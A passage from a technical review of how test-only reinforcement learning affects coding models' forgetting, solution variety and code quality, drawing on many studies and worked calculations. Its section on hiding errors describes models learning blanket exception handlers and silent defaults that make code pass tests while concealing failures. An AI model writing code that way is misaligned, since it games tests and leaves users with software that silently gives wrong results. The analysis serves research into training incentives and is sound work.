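The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. They built a toy task in which a small network saw an image of a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so many different answers were equally right. A curve based on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

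Two further experiments in the toy setting suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. In the first, the team calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, a network fine-tuned on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

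GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways, because it uses the model's own samples and it also pushes down wrong answers. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Objective | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Movement and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Small |
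| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No | Large |

The source of the answers made the difference, as the on-policy argument predicts.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks. Setting the KL coefficient to zero instead of 0.05 changed little, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need the penalty to stay near its starting point.

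### A different account of the same result

Chen and colleagues doubt that the distance a model moves from its starting point explains forgetting as fully as Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. In Chen's experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning compared, the one that moved the model further did not always cause more forgetting.

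In one of these methods, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them for two passes. By Lemma 5.1, those answers come from the closest distribution that always passes, but repeated training on one fixed sample evidently carried the model well past that distribution. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, its average on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 with GRPO, and its measured divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1. Forgetting was mild or absent when they drew new samples at the start of each pass. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from sampling again as the model changes, and a method that reuses old samples heavily may lose some of it.

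Their explanation treats a language model as a distribution with several humps, some for what it already knows and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning stretches the distribution to cover the examples, which draws probability away from the old humps. Reinforcement learning moves the hump nearest to the new task and leaves the others alone. In a simulation with two humps, an objective that mimics supervised fine-tuning lost 12% of the overlap with the old hump by the time it had learned the new task, while one that mimics reinforcement learning lost almost none. With a single hump, the supervised objective lost less than the reinforcement learning objective, 64% compared with 70%. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

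The two accounts have different implications for code quality. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, training should change how the model writes code as little as possible, even on the training problems, but if Chen and colleagues are right, the protection covers mainly what the model does elsewhere. Training on programming problems moves the hump that contains the model's programming style, so its code could change a great deal while it kept its knowledge of history and chemistry.

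### Keeping an ability without keeping the habit

All of this evidence concerns skills. To detect forgetting in programming, Shenfeld and colleagues used only HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Like a test-only reward, HumanEval checks only whether a program works.

A model can also keep the ability to write clean code but stop using it by default. Suppose a model splits long functions into smaller ones in 80% of its programs before training and in only 10% afterwards, but still does it every time a user asks. A test of ability would show no loss, but most users, who don't ask, would get worse code. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt recovered behaviour that a model seemed to have forgotten, which suggests that a model can keep an ability it no longer uses by default. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model also trained on its own samples, and it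 still increasingly mixed languages when no reward discouraged it.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The KL penalty and the theorem use $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$, which averages over what the trained model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting is $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, q)$, which averages over what the starting model wrote and so rises more when an old behaviour disappears. Suppose a model nearly stops writing the helpful comments that it used to put in one program in five. The first measure stays at the 0.22 nats calculated earlier. The second is about 0.88 if one program in a thousand still has such comments, and it rises further as they become rarer. The policy closest to the starting model by the first measure can therefore have lost habits whose loss would clearly raise the second.

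### How chance can favour one style

The reward alone doesn't favour variety among passing programs, so whether a model keeps that variety depends on how training proceeds. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how sampling can drive a model towards a single correct answer.

Take a problem with one clean solution and one tangled solution, both of which pass the tests. The model writes each of them 25% of the time and fails the other 50%. A group of eight attempts averages two clean programs, two tangled ones and four failures, but about four groups in five contain unequal numbers of clean and tangled programs. Suppose the first group has three clean programs, one tangled program and four failures. Every passing program has an advantage of +1 and every failing one −1. Suppose also that the model stores a separate score for each of the three outcomes, with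 probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and that the step size is 0.1. Each copy of a passing program then adds 0.1 to its solution's score, so the clean solution's score rises by 0.3 and the tangled one's by 0.1.

The clean solution now has a probability of 35.6% and the tangled one 29.1%, a ratio of 1.22. The next group will probably contain more clean programs than tangled ones, so the ratio will rise again on average, to about 1.26. If the first group had contained three tangled programs and one clean one, the same process would have favoured tangled code.

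In their Theorem 4.3, Lochab and colleagues give the expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct answers as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \ln \frac{q_t(y_1)}{q_t(y_2)}\right] = \eta A^{+} K \left(q_t(y_1) - q_t(y_2)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A^{+}$ the advantage of a correct answer and $K$ the number of samples. The more common answer gains on the other, and the gain grows with the gap. An answer whose probability falls far below $1/K$ rarely appears in a group at all. A style with a probability of 2%, for example, would be missing from 85% of groups of eight. *Rate or Fate?*, a mathematical model of noisy rewards, has a related result: *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives equations in which probability spreads out evenly among the wrong answers, while the dynamics among the right answers have the opposite sign.

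This seems to contradict Theorem 5.2, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two passing programs never changes when the model can represent any distribution. But Theorem 5.2 assumes that each update fits its target almost exactly, whereas ordinary training takes a small step and then samples again. In a model with a separate score for each answer, small steps increase the probability of the more common passing answer relative to the less common one, even without sampling noise. If the clean solution starts at 20%, the tangled one at 10% and failures at 70%, the ratio of clean to tangled rises from 2 to about 5 by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 14 at 99%.

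Real models don't store a separate score for each program. If a single shared setting controlled the style of every program, passing or failing, and clean programs passed as often as others, training would not push that setting in either direction on average. Only chance would move it, and chance matters less in large batches. The share of clean programs typically differs from its expected 50% by about 25 percentage points among four passing programs, but by only about 3 points among 256 passing programs from many problems. Neural networks probably fall between separate scores and a single shared setting, since they learn some habits that apply everywhere and some solutions that apply to a single kind of problem.

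### Evidence that training reduces variety

Lochab and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a toy setting with three correct answers. GRPO concentrated probability on the answer that was most common at the start, and when all three were equally likely, it settled on an arbitrary one. They then trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics without a KL penalty, using either GRPO or their own variant, which gives larger updates to correct answers that the model rarely writes. Compared with GRPO, the variant raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Correct answers to the same problem also became more varied, with the average share of expressions in one answer that didn't appear in the others rising from 0.182 to 0.215. GRPO had therefore produced less variety than the models were capable of, although this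 comparison doesn't show how much of the starting models' variety was lost in training.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared models before and after training on several tasks, including code. For the code task, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write SQL database queries. They tested it on two SQL benchmarks, Bird, which matched the training data, and Spider, which did not. They also tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, which the training had not covered. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first counting only the model's single most likely answer, then counting a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded.

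| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| With the usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |

Before training, 15 extra attempts solved another 33% of the Bird problems, but after GRPO they solved only another 9%. Training had improved the model's first answer but made its other attempts much less varied. The loss on mathematics also counts against the claim that reinforcement learning hardly forgets, though much of the disagreement may come from how forgetting is measured. A test of single answers can miss the loss of solutions that a model finds only occasionally, while repeated attempts reveal it. The usual KL penalty reduced the loss on Bird but worsened the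 loss on mathematics.

Success over many attempts only indirectly measures changes in style. If a model once wrote five different correct queries for a problem and now always writes the same one of them, its score on that problem doesn't change. Its overall score falls only if its narrower range of solutions fails on other problems. Li and colleagues report that training with the usual KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while penalizing the divergence in the other direction preserved several. But neither they nor Lochab and colleagues measured whether the solutions the models kept writing were more readable than those they stopped writing.

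When training reduces variety by amplifying whatever is already common, the effect on code quality depends on the starting model's habits. If a model writes clean code three times out of four, it would tend to lose its occasional tangled programs, and the average quality of its code would rise. But a model that puts needless exception handlers in 60% of its programs could end up putting them in nearly all of them, even if the handlers never helped a program pass.

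## Whether well-structured code passes tests more often

The KL penalty and on-policy sampling can at best preserve the style a model starts with. If clean programs pass tests more often than tangled ones, a test-only reward could improve that style, because each update would favour clean code even though no test measures it. But tangled programs could also pass more often, and some bad habits, such as hiding errors, help programs pass certain tests.

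### Why structure might affect correctness

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so early choices about structure become part of the input for everything that follows. A variable name like `remaining_budget` still shows what the value means fifty lines later. With a name like `x2`, the model has to infer the meaning again from the code that computed the value, and it may get it wrong. Deep nesting causes a similar problem because the right next line depends on every condition that holds at that point, whereas in a small function it depends on a few arguments and a single task.

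Cleaner structure could matter even if it has only a small effect on each choice. Suppose a program requires 100 choices and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 37% of programs (0.99¹⁰⁰) have all 100 choices right. If cleaner structure lowers the error rate to 0.8%, that share rises to about 45%.

Clean structure can also introduce errors. A model that splits a program into functions can pass arguments in the wrong order or use a function as if it returned something else. In an existing project, changing a shared function is tidier than editing a copy, but it might break other code that calls the function, which editing a copy can't do. And a model that reasons at length may make the difficult choices before it writes any code, so the structure of the final program would have less effect on whether it passes the tests.

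Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support for a link between code structure and passing tests in *Clean Code, Better Models*. They used a language model to remove most of the code smells from a large collection of Python functions from GitHub, then fine-tuned other models on the cleaned code. Qwen-Coder's code completion performance improved by up to 12.2%. The reported gains come from training on cleaned code, evaluating on it, or both, so part of the improvement may only mean that clean code is easier to predict. That would fit the mechanism above, but it doesn't show that clean programs pass more tests.

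Clean structure and correctness could also go together because both result from understanding the problem. A model that hasn't found the right approach may add many special cases instead of solving the problem directly. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that the number of comments often varied more among incorrect programs than among correct ones, and suggests that models may add comments when they are unsure. If so, removing the comments would not make those programs pass.

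The effect of training depends on whether clean structure itself helps programs pass or only tends to accompany the right plan. Suppose a model picks the right plan half the time, and then writes clean code 80% of the time after a right plan and 40% after a wrong one. Overall, 60% of its programs are clean. If only the plan affects whether a program passes, training makes the right plan more common, and the share of clean code rises towards 80%. It stops there because clean and tangled programs that follow the same plan pass equally often, so on average training doesn't favour either. Training will keep raising the share beyond 80% only if clean structure itself makes programs more likely to pass.

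### Training compares only programs written for the same prompt

Because GRPO compares programs only within a group, it favours clean code only if clean programs pass more often among those written for the same prompt. Suppose that four programs in a group of eight pass, which gives them advantages of +1 and the failing ones −1, and that on a quality scale from 0 to 1 the passing programs average 0.7 and the failing ones 0.6. The average of advantage times quality is then

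$$\frac{4(1)(0.7) + 4(-1)(0.6)}{8} = +0.05$$

This number measures how strongly the update raises quality. If the update multiplies the probability of each passing program by 1.1 and of each failing program by 0.9, mean quality rises from 0.650 to 0.655. If the failing programs were cleaner by the same margin, the number would be −0.05 and mean quality would fall.

For any share $p$ of passing programs, with mean quality $Q_P$ among those that pass and $Q_F$ among those that fail, the average is

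$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i Q_i = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(Q_P - Q_F)$$

For the same gap in quality, the pressure toward well-structured code is 0.05 when four of the eight programs pass and about 0.033 when only one does. When all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so the pressure disappears however much the programs differ in quality. It therefore fades on any problem the model learns to solve reliably, and returns only if developers supply harder problems or stricter tests.

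A correlation between quality and passing across problems doesn't make training favour clean code. Suppose a model writes eight programs for each of two problems. On the easy problem, six pass and all eight have a quality of 0.8. On the hard problem, two pass and all eight have a quality of 0.5. Across both problems, the passing programs average 0.725 and the failing ones 0.575. But all the programs for a given problem have the same quality, so neither problem's update favours clean code.

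Correlations across models have the same limitation. If Claude writes cleaner and more correct code than a small open model, that difference does not affect the advantages computed when either model is trained. Yet most published evidence compares different models or different problems.

### Whether stronger models write cleaner code

Kadam tested thirteen current models on programming contest problems published after July 1, 2026, too late to be in their training data. The models solved between about 22% and 70% of the problems on the first attempt. Those that solved more tended to have fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96) and higher quality scores from a language model acting as judge (0.90). Speed was only weakly related to the share of problems solved, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.15 on two measures of efficiency, so the better models weren't better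 at everything.

These correlations are very high, but the models fall into distinct groups. The closed models solved 67% to 70% of the problems, the leading open ones 41% to 62%, and three smaller open ones 22% to 28%. Differences between these groups in size, training data, and rewards for style could explain much of the correlation. Kadam also scored quality on every program, including those that failed. A weak model contributes more failed programs, which may be messy because the model could not solve the problem.

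Kadam's employer, Cerby, funded the work, and most of the human raters who checked the automated scores were Kadam's colleagues. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models being judged. A second judge from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.79), but it was also one of the thirteen models. The analyser results don't depend on either judge, which makes the overall pattern more credible than any single score.

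By contrast, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) reports "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. The three researchers had five older models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and checked the programs with SonarQube, a static analyser. All three work at Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and their conclusion that passing tests is not enough supports the case for buying such a tool.

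Their measure of issues in passing code also counts issues in programs that failed and in programs from one of the three task collections, for which the team ran no tests. The figures in their results equal the number of issues found in all 4,442 programs divided by the product of the pass rate and 4,442. The table gives these figures, with lines per task calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per "passing task" | Issues per 1,000 lines |
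|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 2.11 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 2.04 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.77 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.89 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 1.45 | 32.5 |

The correlation between pass rate and issues per "passing task", calculated from these numbers, is about 0.78, while the correlation between pass rate and issues per thousand lines is about −0.89. Stronger models therefore tend to have more issues per passing task but fewer per thousand lines. The main reason is length, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code per task as OpenCoder-8B. The two studies agree on issues per thousand lines, which Kadam also measures. Five models are too few to establish either correlation, and it isn't obvious which measure matters more to someone maintaining the code, because a long program with few issues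 per line can still take longer to understand than a short one with many.

Dead, unused or redundant code also made up a smaller share of code smells in Claude Sonnet 4's output (15%) than in OpenCoder-8B's (43%), while the share from excessive complexity was higher (4.3% against 2.8%). Stronger models may leave less unneeded code but write more elaborate programs, and a single quality score would hide that difference.

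### Passing and failing programs across many problems

Comparing passing programs directly with failing ones is more informative. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Passing programs were longer on average and had more comments. They also scored higher on the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines length and complexity, and had fewer maintainability issues in SonarQube.

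This looks like the link that GRPO needs, but Huang and colleagues pooled programs from different problems and models, so problem difficulty could explain the link. Even among passing programs from OpenAI's o3 alone, the average number of maintainability issues rose from 0.69 on easy problems to 2.12 on hard ones.

Their results for single models at a single level of difficulty come closer to the right comparison. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1-0528's programs averaged 2.34 maintainability issues overall, while the passing ones averaged 1.85. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the averages were 2.65 and 2.38. But Mistral-Large's passing programs had more issues, 2.77 compared with 1.84 overall, perhaps because so few of its programs on hard problems passed. The advantage of passing programs for DeepSeek and Qwen is partly due to their being shorter. Per line, DeepSeek's gap shrinks from 21% to about 10%,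 and Qwen's from 10% to about 4%. Some of the remaining gap may also come from difficulty, since some hard problems are harder than others.

Other studies examine whether models fail more often on problems that call for complex code. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that they do on LiveCodeBench, where individual complexity measures explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates, but the relationship was weak or absent on three other benchmarks. *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only −0.063 between success and the complexity of the expected solution. Both results concern how hard the problem is, which a model can't change by writing tidier code.

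*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) used 53 complexity measures to predict whether a program would pass, and found a clear relationship, especially on HumanEval. One of its examples shows how such a relationship can arise without poor structure causing the failures. GPT-4o was asked to return the even digits between two numbers, but it misread the task and its program failed because it returned all even numbers, including those above 9. The program was short and readable, yet it scored 94.89 on a measure of mental effort, compared with 48.60 for a correct one.

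### Patches that pass tests but fail review

In larger projects, maintainers can judge whether a change is good enough to accept. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 pull requests, or proposed changes, from five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

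Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem, so the rejections don't measure readability alone. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of changes that passed the tests (61, 60 and 63), but GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the two Claude models. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from code quality. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and METR notes that better prompting might fix many of the problems.

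Code can pass tests and still be bad, but this doesn't mean that bad code passes more often. To find out, one would also need to know how clean the failing changes were. METR had maintainers review only 31 of those, covering 27 issues, and on just one issue found a valid change that the tests had wrongly rejected. The review checked whether the tests rejected valid changes, and its result is consistent with failing changes being cleaner than passing ones, messier, or no different in style.

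Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark has the same gap. Lu and colleagues divided each task's criteria into blockers, which a change must satisfy for a maintainer to accept it, and other signs of quality such as style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, however readable it is. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Kadam reports a correlation of 0.91 across models between FrontierCode scores and success on another set of software tasks. The scoring rule accounts for part of that correlation, because a FrontierCode solution scores zero unless it works.

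Cognition ran every model five times on each task at each level of reasoning effort. If it published the quality ratings for all those attempts, including failed ones, other researchers could compare passing and failing code changes for the same task. An independent analysis would be worth having because Cognition has a commercial interest in the results.

### Evidence from the same prompt

Very little published work compares the quality of passing and failing programs that one model wrote for the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for GRPO. The closest evidence comes from experiments that select or rewrite programs for quality and then check whether they still work.

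In one of Kadam's experiments, a model wrote several programs for each prompt, and a ranking based partly on static analysers' findings chose one. As the number of programs per prompt grew, the chosen ones had fewer maintainability issues, but on both Gemma models that Kadam tested, they passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, less often. This is weak evidence against a link between having fewer issues and passing tests, because the larger Gemma model already passed about 96% of the time and had little room to improve. On contests too recent for the models to have seen, the chosen programs did about as well as single attempts, though the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

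Kadam also had models revise their programs to remove the analysers' warnings. The revisions cut maintainability issues per thousand lines by more than 60%, but lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by 5 to 10 percentage points for three models and raised it by 3.6 points for a fourth. Pass rates on the recent contests again showed no clear change. A language model judged the revised code to be worse than the code chosen by ranking, so removing warnings may not have made it cleaner in any useful sense. The models also revised programs they had already written, so the experiment can't test whether clean structure helps during writing.

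Sepidband and colleagues got a more encouraging result by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite programs that failed, with different values for the five complexity measures that best predicted success. Its pass rate on HumanEval rose by 35.71%, compared with 12.5% when the feedback came only from running the code. But they didn't ask for lower values, so the gain may have come from pushing the model to try another approach, whether or not it was simpler.

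A direct test would take fairly little work, because the public LiveCodeBench collection already contains ten programs from each model for each prompt. Huang and colleagues used only the first. Someone could score all ten for quality, subtract the mean for that model and prompt, and compare the programs that passed with those that failed. The comparison would need to adjust for length. Companies that train coding models have much better data, since each reinforcement run produces groups of programs with their test results. Until someone publishes this comparison, we don't know whether $Q_P - Q_F$ is usually positive or how large it is.

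### How hiding an error can help a program pass

Consider a function that looks up the price of an item in a shop's database:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.query_price(item_id)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the lookup fails for any reason, the function's error handler returns 0. The rest of the program can't tell whether the item is free or the database is down, so the shop may give items away. A version that didn't hide the failure would leave out the handler, and a failed lookup would stop the program with an error message. The forum post *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* gives a similar example and points out that because the handler hides the failure, the code is more likely to pass integration tests, which check that the parts of a system work together.

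Whether the handler helps depends on the test. Suppose a misspelled table name makes every lookup fail in 10% of a model's programs, and the mistake is equally common with and without the handler.

| Test | Pass rate without handler | Pass rate with handler | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order page loads without crashing | 90% | 100% | Favours the handler |
| The price of a free item is 0 | 90% | 100% | Favours the handler |
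| The price of a particular item is 25 | 90% | 90% | No push either way |
| A lost connection raises an error | 100% | 0% | Penalizes the handler |

The first test checks only that the program keeps running. The second checks a value, but the right answer is the same as the default. The third removes the handler's advantage, because 0 is the wrong answer, but doesn't give the honest version an advantage either. Only the last test deliberately causes a fault and checks that the error reaches the caller.

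Partial credit can also favour the version with the handler. Suppose a test gives the program ten inputs in a single run, and a fault affects only the seventh. Without the handler, the program crashes there and gets credit for six. With the handler, it gives one wrong answer, carries on, and gets credit for nine. If the reward requires all ten answers to be right, both versions get nothing. If the test runs the program separately on each input, both get credit for nine.

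A fairly small number of tests that create faults could offset many tests that reward hiding them. Suppose half of the model's programs have the handler, and one general habit controls whether the model writes such handlers. In the table, the handler raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points on the page-loading test and lowers it by 100 on the lost-connection test. Without dividing by the standard deviation, one problem with the lost-connection test would balance ten with the page-loading test. GRPO does divide by it, which gives more weight to problems that nearly every program passes, so one would balance only about four. If most training problems have no tests that create faults, even a slight advantage for the handler can build up over many updates.

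Many developers believe that reinforcement learning has had this effect. Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a widely shared post that models after reinforcement learning were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the error. He was describing finished models without measurements, as Teo and colleagues were in their similar complaint, and he said he didn't know what the companies' training involved. The habit is evidently common, but neither account shows that programs with such exception handlers passed more often during training.

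The same forum post describes less obvious versions of the habit, such as checking whether an attribute exists when it always should, or supplying a default for a missing dictionary entry. In Python, `prices.get(item_id, 0)` hides a missing price just as the handler above does. Static analysers often flag a blanket exception handler, but they are unlikely to flag this line, which is short and idiomatic. If training replaced such handlers with defaults like this one, a study that relied on analysers could report that code quality had improved.

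## Whether models that debug their own code learn to write readable code

Coding agents have to reread their own code, unlike models that write a program in a single attempt. They run it, read the error messages and make repairs, often over dozens of steps. If readable code is easier for the model to repair, a test-only reward could favour it even when structure makes no difference to the first attempt. Such an effect is plausible, but the evidence suggests that it is small, shrinks as models improve, and may not produce code that people find readable.

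### How an episode of debugging works

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, to fix issues in real Python projects. The agent gets a description of the issue and a copy of the project. It can search files, edit lines and run commands, and it reads the output of each command before choosing the next, so it can run code it has written, read the error and reopen the file to correct it. It receives a reward only after it submits a patch. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if the episode took too many steps. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39%. About 9 of those 28 points came from an earlier stage, in which the team tuned the model on its own successful attempts.

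*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) found that models could fix more of their programs when prompted to explain the code and read the results of running it. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to improve their programs over several attempts. Both papers measured whether the programs worked, but not how readable they were.

Let $p$ be the chance that the first attempt works and $s$ the chance that the model can repair a failed attempt. With one repair allowed, the chance of final success is

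$$F = p + (1 - p)s$$

If readable code raises $s$ by some amount, $F$ rises by that amount times $1 - p$. The table shows what happens when readability raises repair success from 0.3 to 0.4.

| First-attempt success | Final success, less readable code | Final success, more readable code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| 70% | 79% | 82% | 3 points |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 1 point |

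The incentive shrinks as the model improves because there are fewer failures to repair. If the more readable style makes the first attempt less likely to work, a drop of 8.3 percentage points cancels the benefit when $p$ is 0.5, but a drop of 1.7 points is enough when $p$ is 0.9.

Allowing more repair attempts doesn't necessarily strengthen the incentive to write readable code. If the first attempt passes with probability $p$ and each of $k$ independent repairs succeeds with probability $s$, final success is $1 - (1-p)(1-s)^k$. At $p = 0.5$, if readability raises $s$ from 0.3 to 0.4, final success rises by 6.5 percentage points with two repairs but only 1.1 with ten, because a model with ten repairs usually succeeds anyway. Real repairs aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a bug may keep misunderstanding it. Extra repairs therefore probably help less than this formula implies.

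Developers can keep the incentive from weakening by making the training problems harder. Before the second stage of reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the agent already solved about two-thirds of the time. Removing them keeps $p$ low in training, though most of the code the model writes for users may still be for problems it solves at the first attempt.

Debugging can also reduce the incentive to hide errors. In the earlier shop example, a blanket exception handler raised the pass rate on the page-loading test from 90% to 100%. Without the handler, a misspelled table name crashes the program, and the error message includes the missing table's name. If the model then repairs the mistake 80% of the time, final success without the handler is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%, so the handler's advantage falls from 10 points to 2.

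On a test that expects a price of 25, the handler now makes success less likely. The program returns 0 with no explanation, and if the model can repair only 30% of such failures, the final success rate is 93% with the handler and 98% without it. These repair rates are invented, but the mechanism is realistic, because a model that has to debug its code benefits from informative errors. This may be the best reason to expect multi-turn training to improve one aspect of code quality.

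### Why the reward gives weak credit for readability

In a fifty-step episode, a clear variable name chosen at step 5 might make a repair possible at step 30. As in single-attempt training, every token gets the same advantage, so the name gets no more credit for the success than any other token. If the episode fails for an unrelated reason, the update makes the clear name less likely along with everything else.

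Averaged over many episodes, the irrelevant effects cancel and a small benefit from readability remains. Suppose that half of the model's first drafts are readable, and that episodes with readable drafts succeed 70% of the time and the others 65%. In a large group, each successful episode has an advantage of about +0.69 and each failed one about −1.44. The average advantage is only about +0.05 for readable drafts and −0.05 for the others. The difference in success would take about 1,400 episodes to reach twice its standard error, or about 9,700 if the success rates were 94% and 93%. Training can still respond to such a small signal if the same habit matters on many problems, but chance can easily outweigh it over shorter stretches.

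The agent also has less incentive to write readable code because it can see its whole history when it chooses each command. Golubev and colleagues allowed a history of up to 131,000 tokens. If the agent calls a variable `x2`, it can look back at the reasoning in which it decided what `x2` meant, which isn't available to a person who opens the file a year later. Readable code should therefore matter more to an agent when the history has become too long to keep, or when a new session starts with only the files.

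A penalty for long episodes could strengthen the incentive to write readable code if clean code saves steps. If the penalty starts at 40 steps and grows linearly to a full point at 80, an episode of 60 steps loses 0.5. If cleaner code shortened that episode by 7%, to about 56 steps, the penalty would fall by about 0.1, twice the 0.05 gain from better repairs in the earlier example. This could reward readability even when clean and messy code end up passing the same tests. However, the reward would no longer depend only on tests, and it may also favour terse code or fewer checks.

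### Whether models can change clean code more safely

All of this assumes that readable code is easier for models to repair. Borg and colleagues tested a related question, whether models can change healthy code without breaking it. They selected 5,000 Python solutions to programming contest problems, half with a CodeHealth score of at least 9 and half below it. Each solution had 60 to 120 lines, passed its tests and contained at least one code smell. The team removed the comments, then asked five open models of about 20 to 30 billion parameters to rewrite every program to be easier to maintain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running the same model, cost more to use, so they rewrote only a random 1,000 of the programs. The table gives the percentage of rewritten programs that still passed all their tests.

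| Model or agent | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 80.7 | 72.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1 | 53.0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7 | 40.6 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| Claude Code | 96.2 | 94.8 |

All five open models broke healthy programs significantly less often than unhealthy ones. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Claude Code showed a significant difference, but the smaller sample could have hidden one. For Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7.1-point advantage for healthy code to a 1.6-point disadvantage. When the team divided the CodeHealth scores more finely, Sonnet's break rate fell as the scores rose. This suggests that stronger models handle messy code better, but that it still affects them.

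Claude Code did well partly by attempting less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and well over half of its working rewrites had the same CodeHealth score as the original. It couldn't run code in this set-up, so the experiment didn't test debugging.

The unhealthy programs may also have broken more often because they had more to fix, and each change is another chance to break something. Among Qwen's working rewrites, 47% of those that began as unhealthy code got a higher CodeHealth score, compared with 27% of those that began healthy. A fairer test of repair would be to plant the same bug in a clean and a messy version of a program and ask the models for the smallest fix.

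CodeHealth also predicted individual failures poorly. The team combined it with program length and perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, to predict which rewrites would break. The predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though CodeHealth was the most useful of the three measures. The team includes CodeScene employees and recommends using CodeHealth to decide where to deploy AI tools, but it has published its notebooks, so others can check the analysis.

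If the 8.6-point difference for Qwen carried over to repair, it would raise final success by 4.3 points at $p = 0.5$. For a model with $p = 0.9$ and Sonnet's difference of 2.7 points, the gain would be less than 0.3 points. Stronger models have fewer failures to repair and also seem to be less affected by messy code, so the incentive may shrink faster than the formula alone implies.

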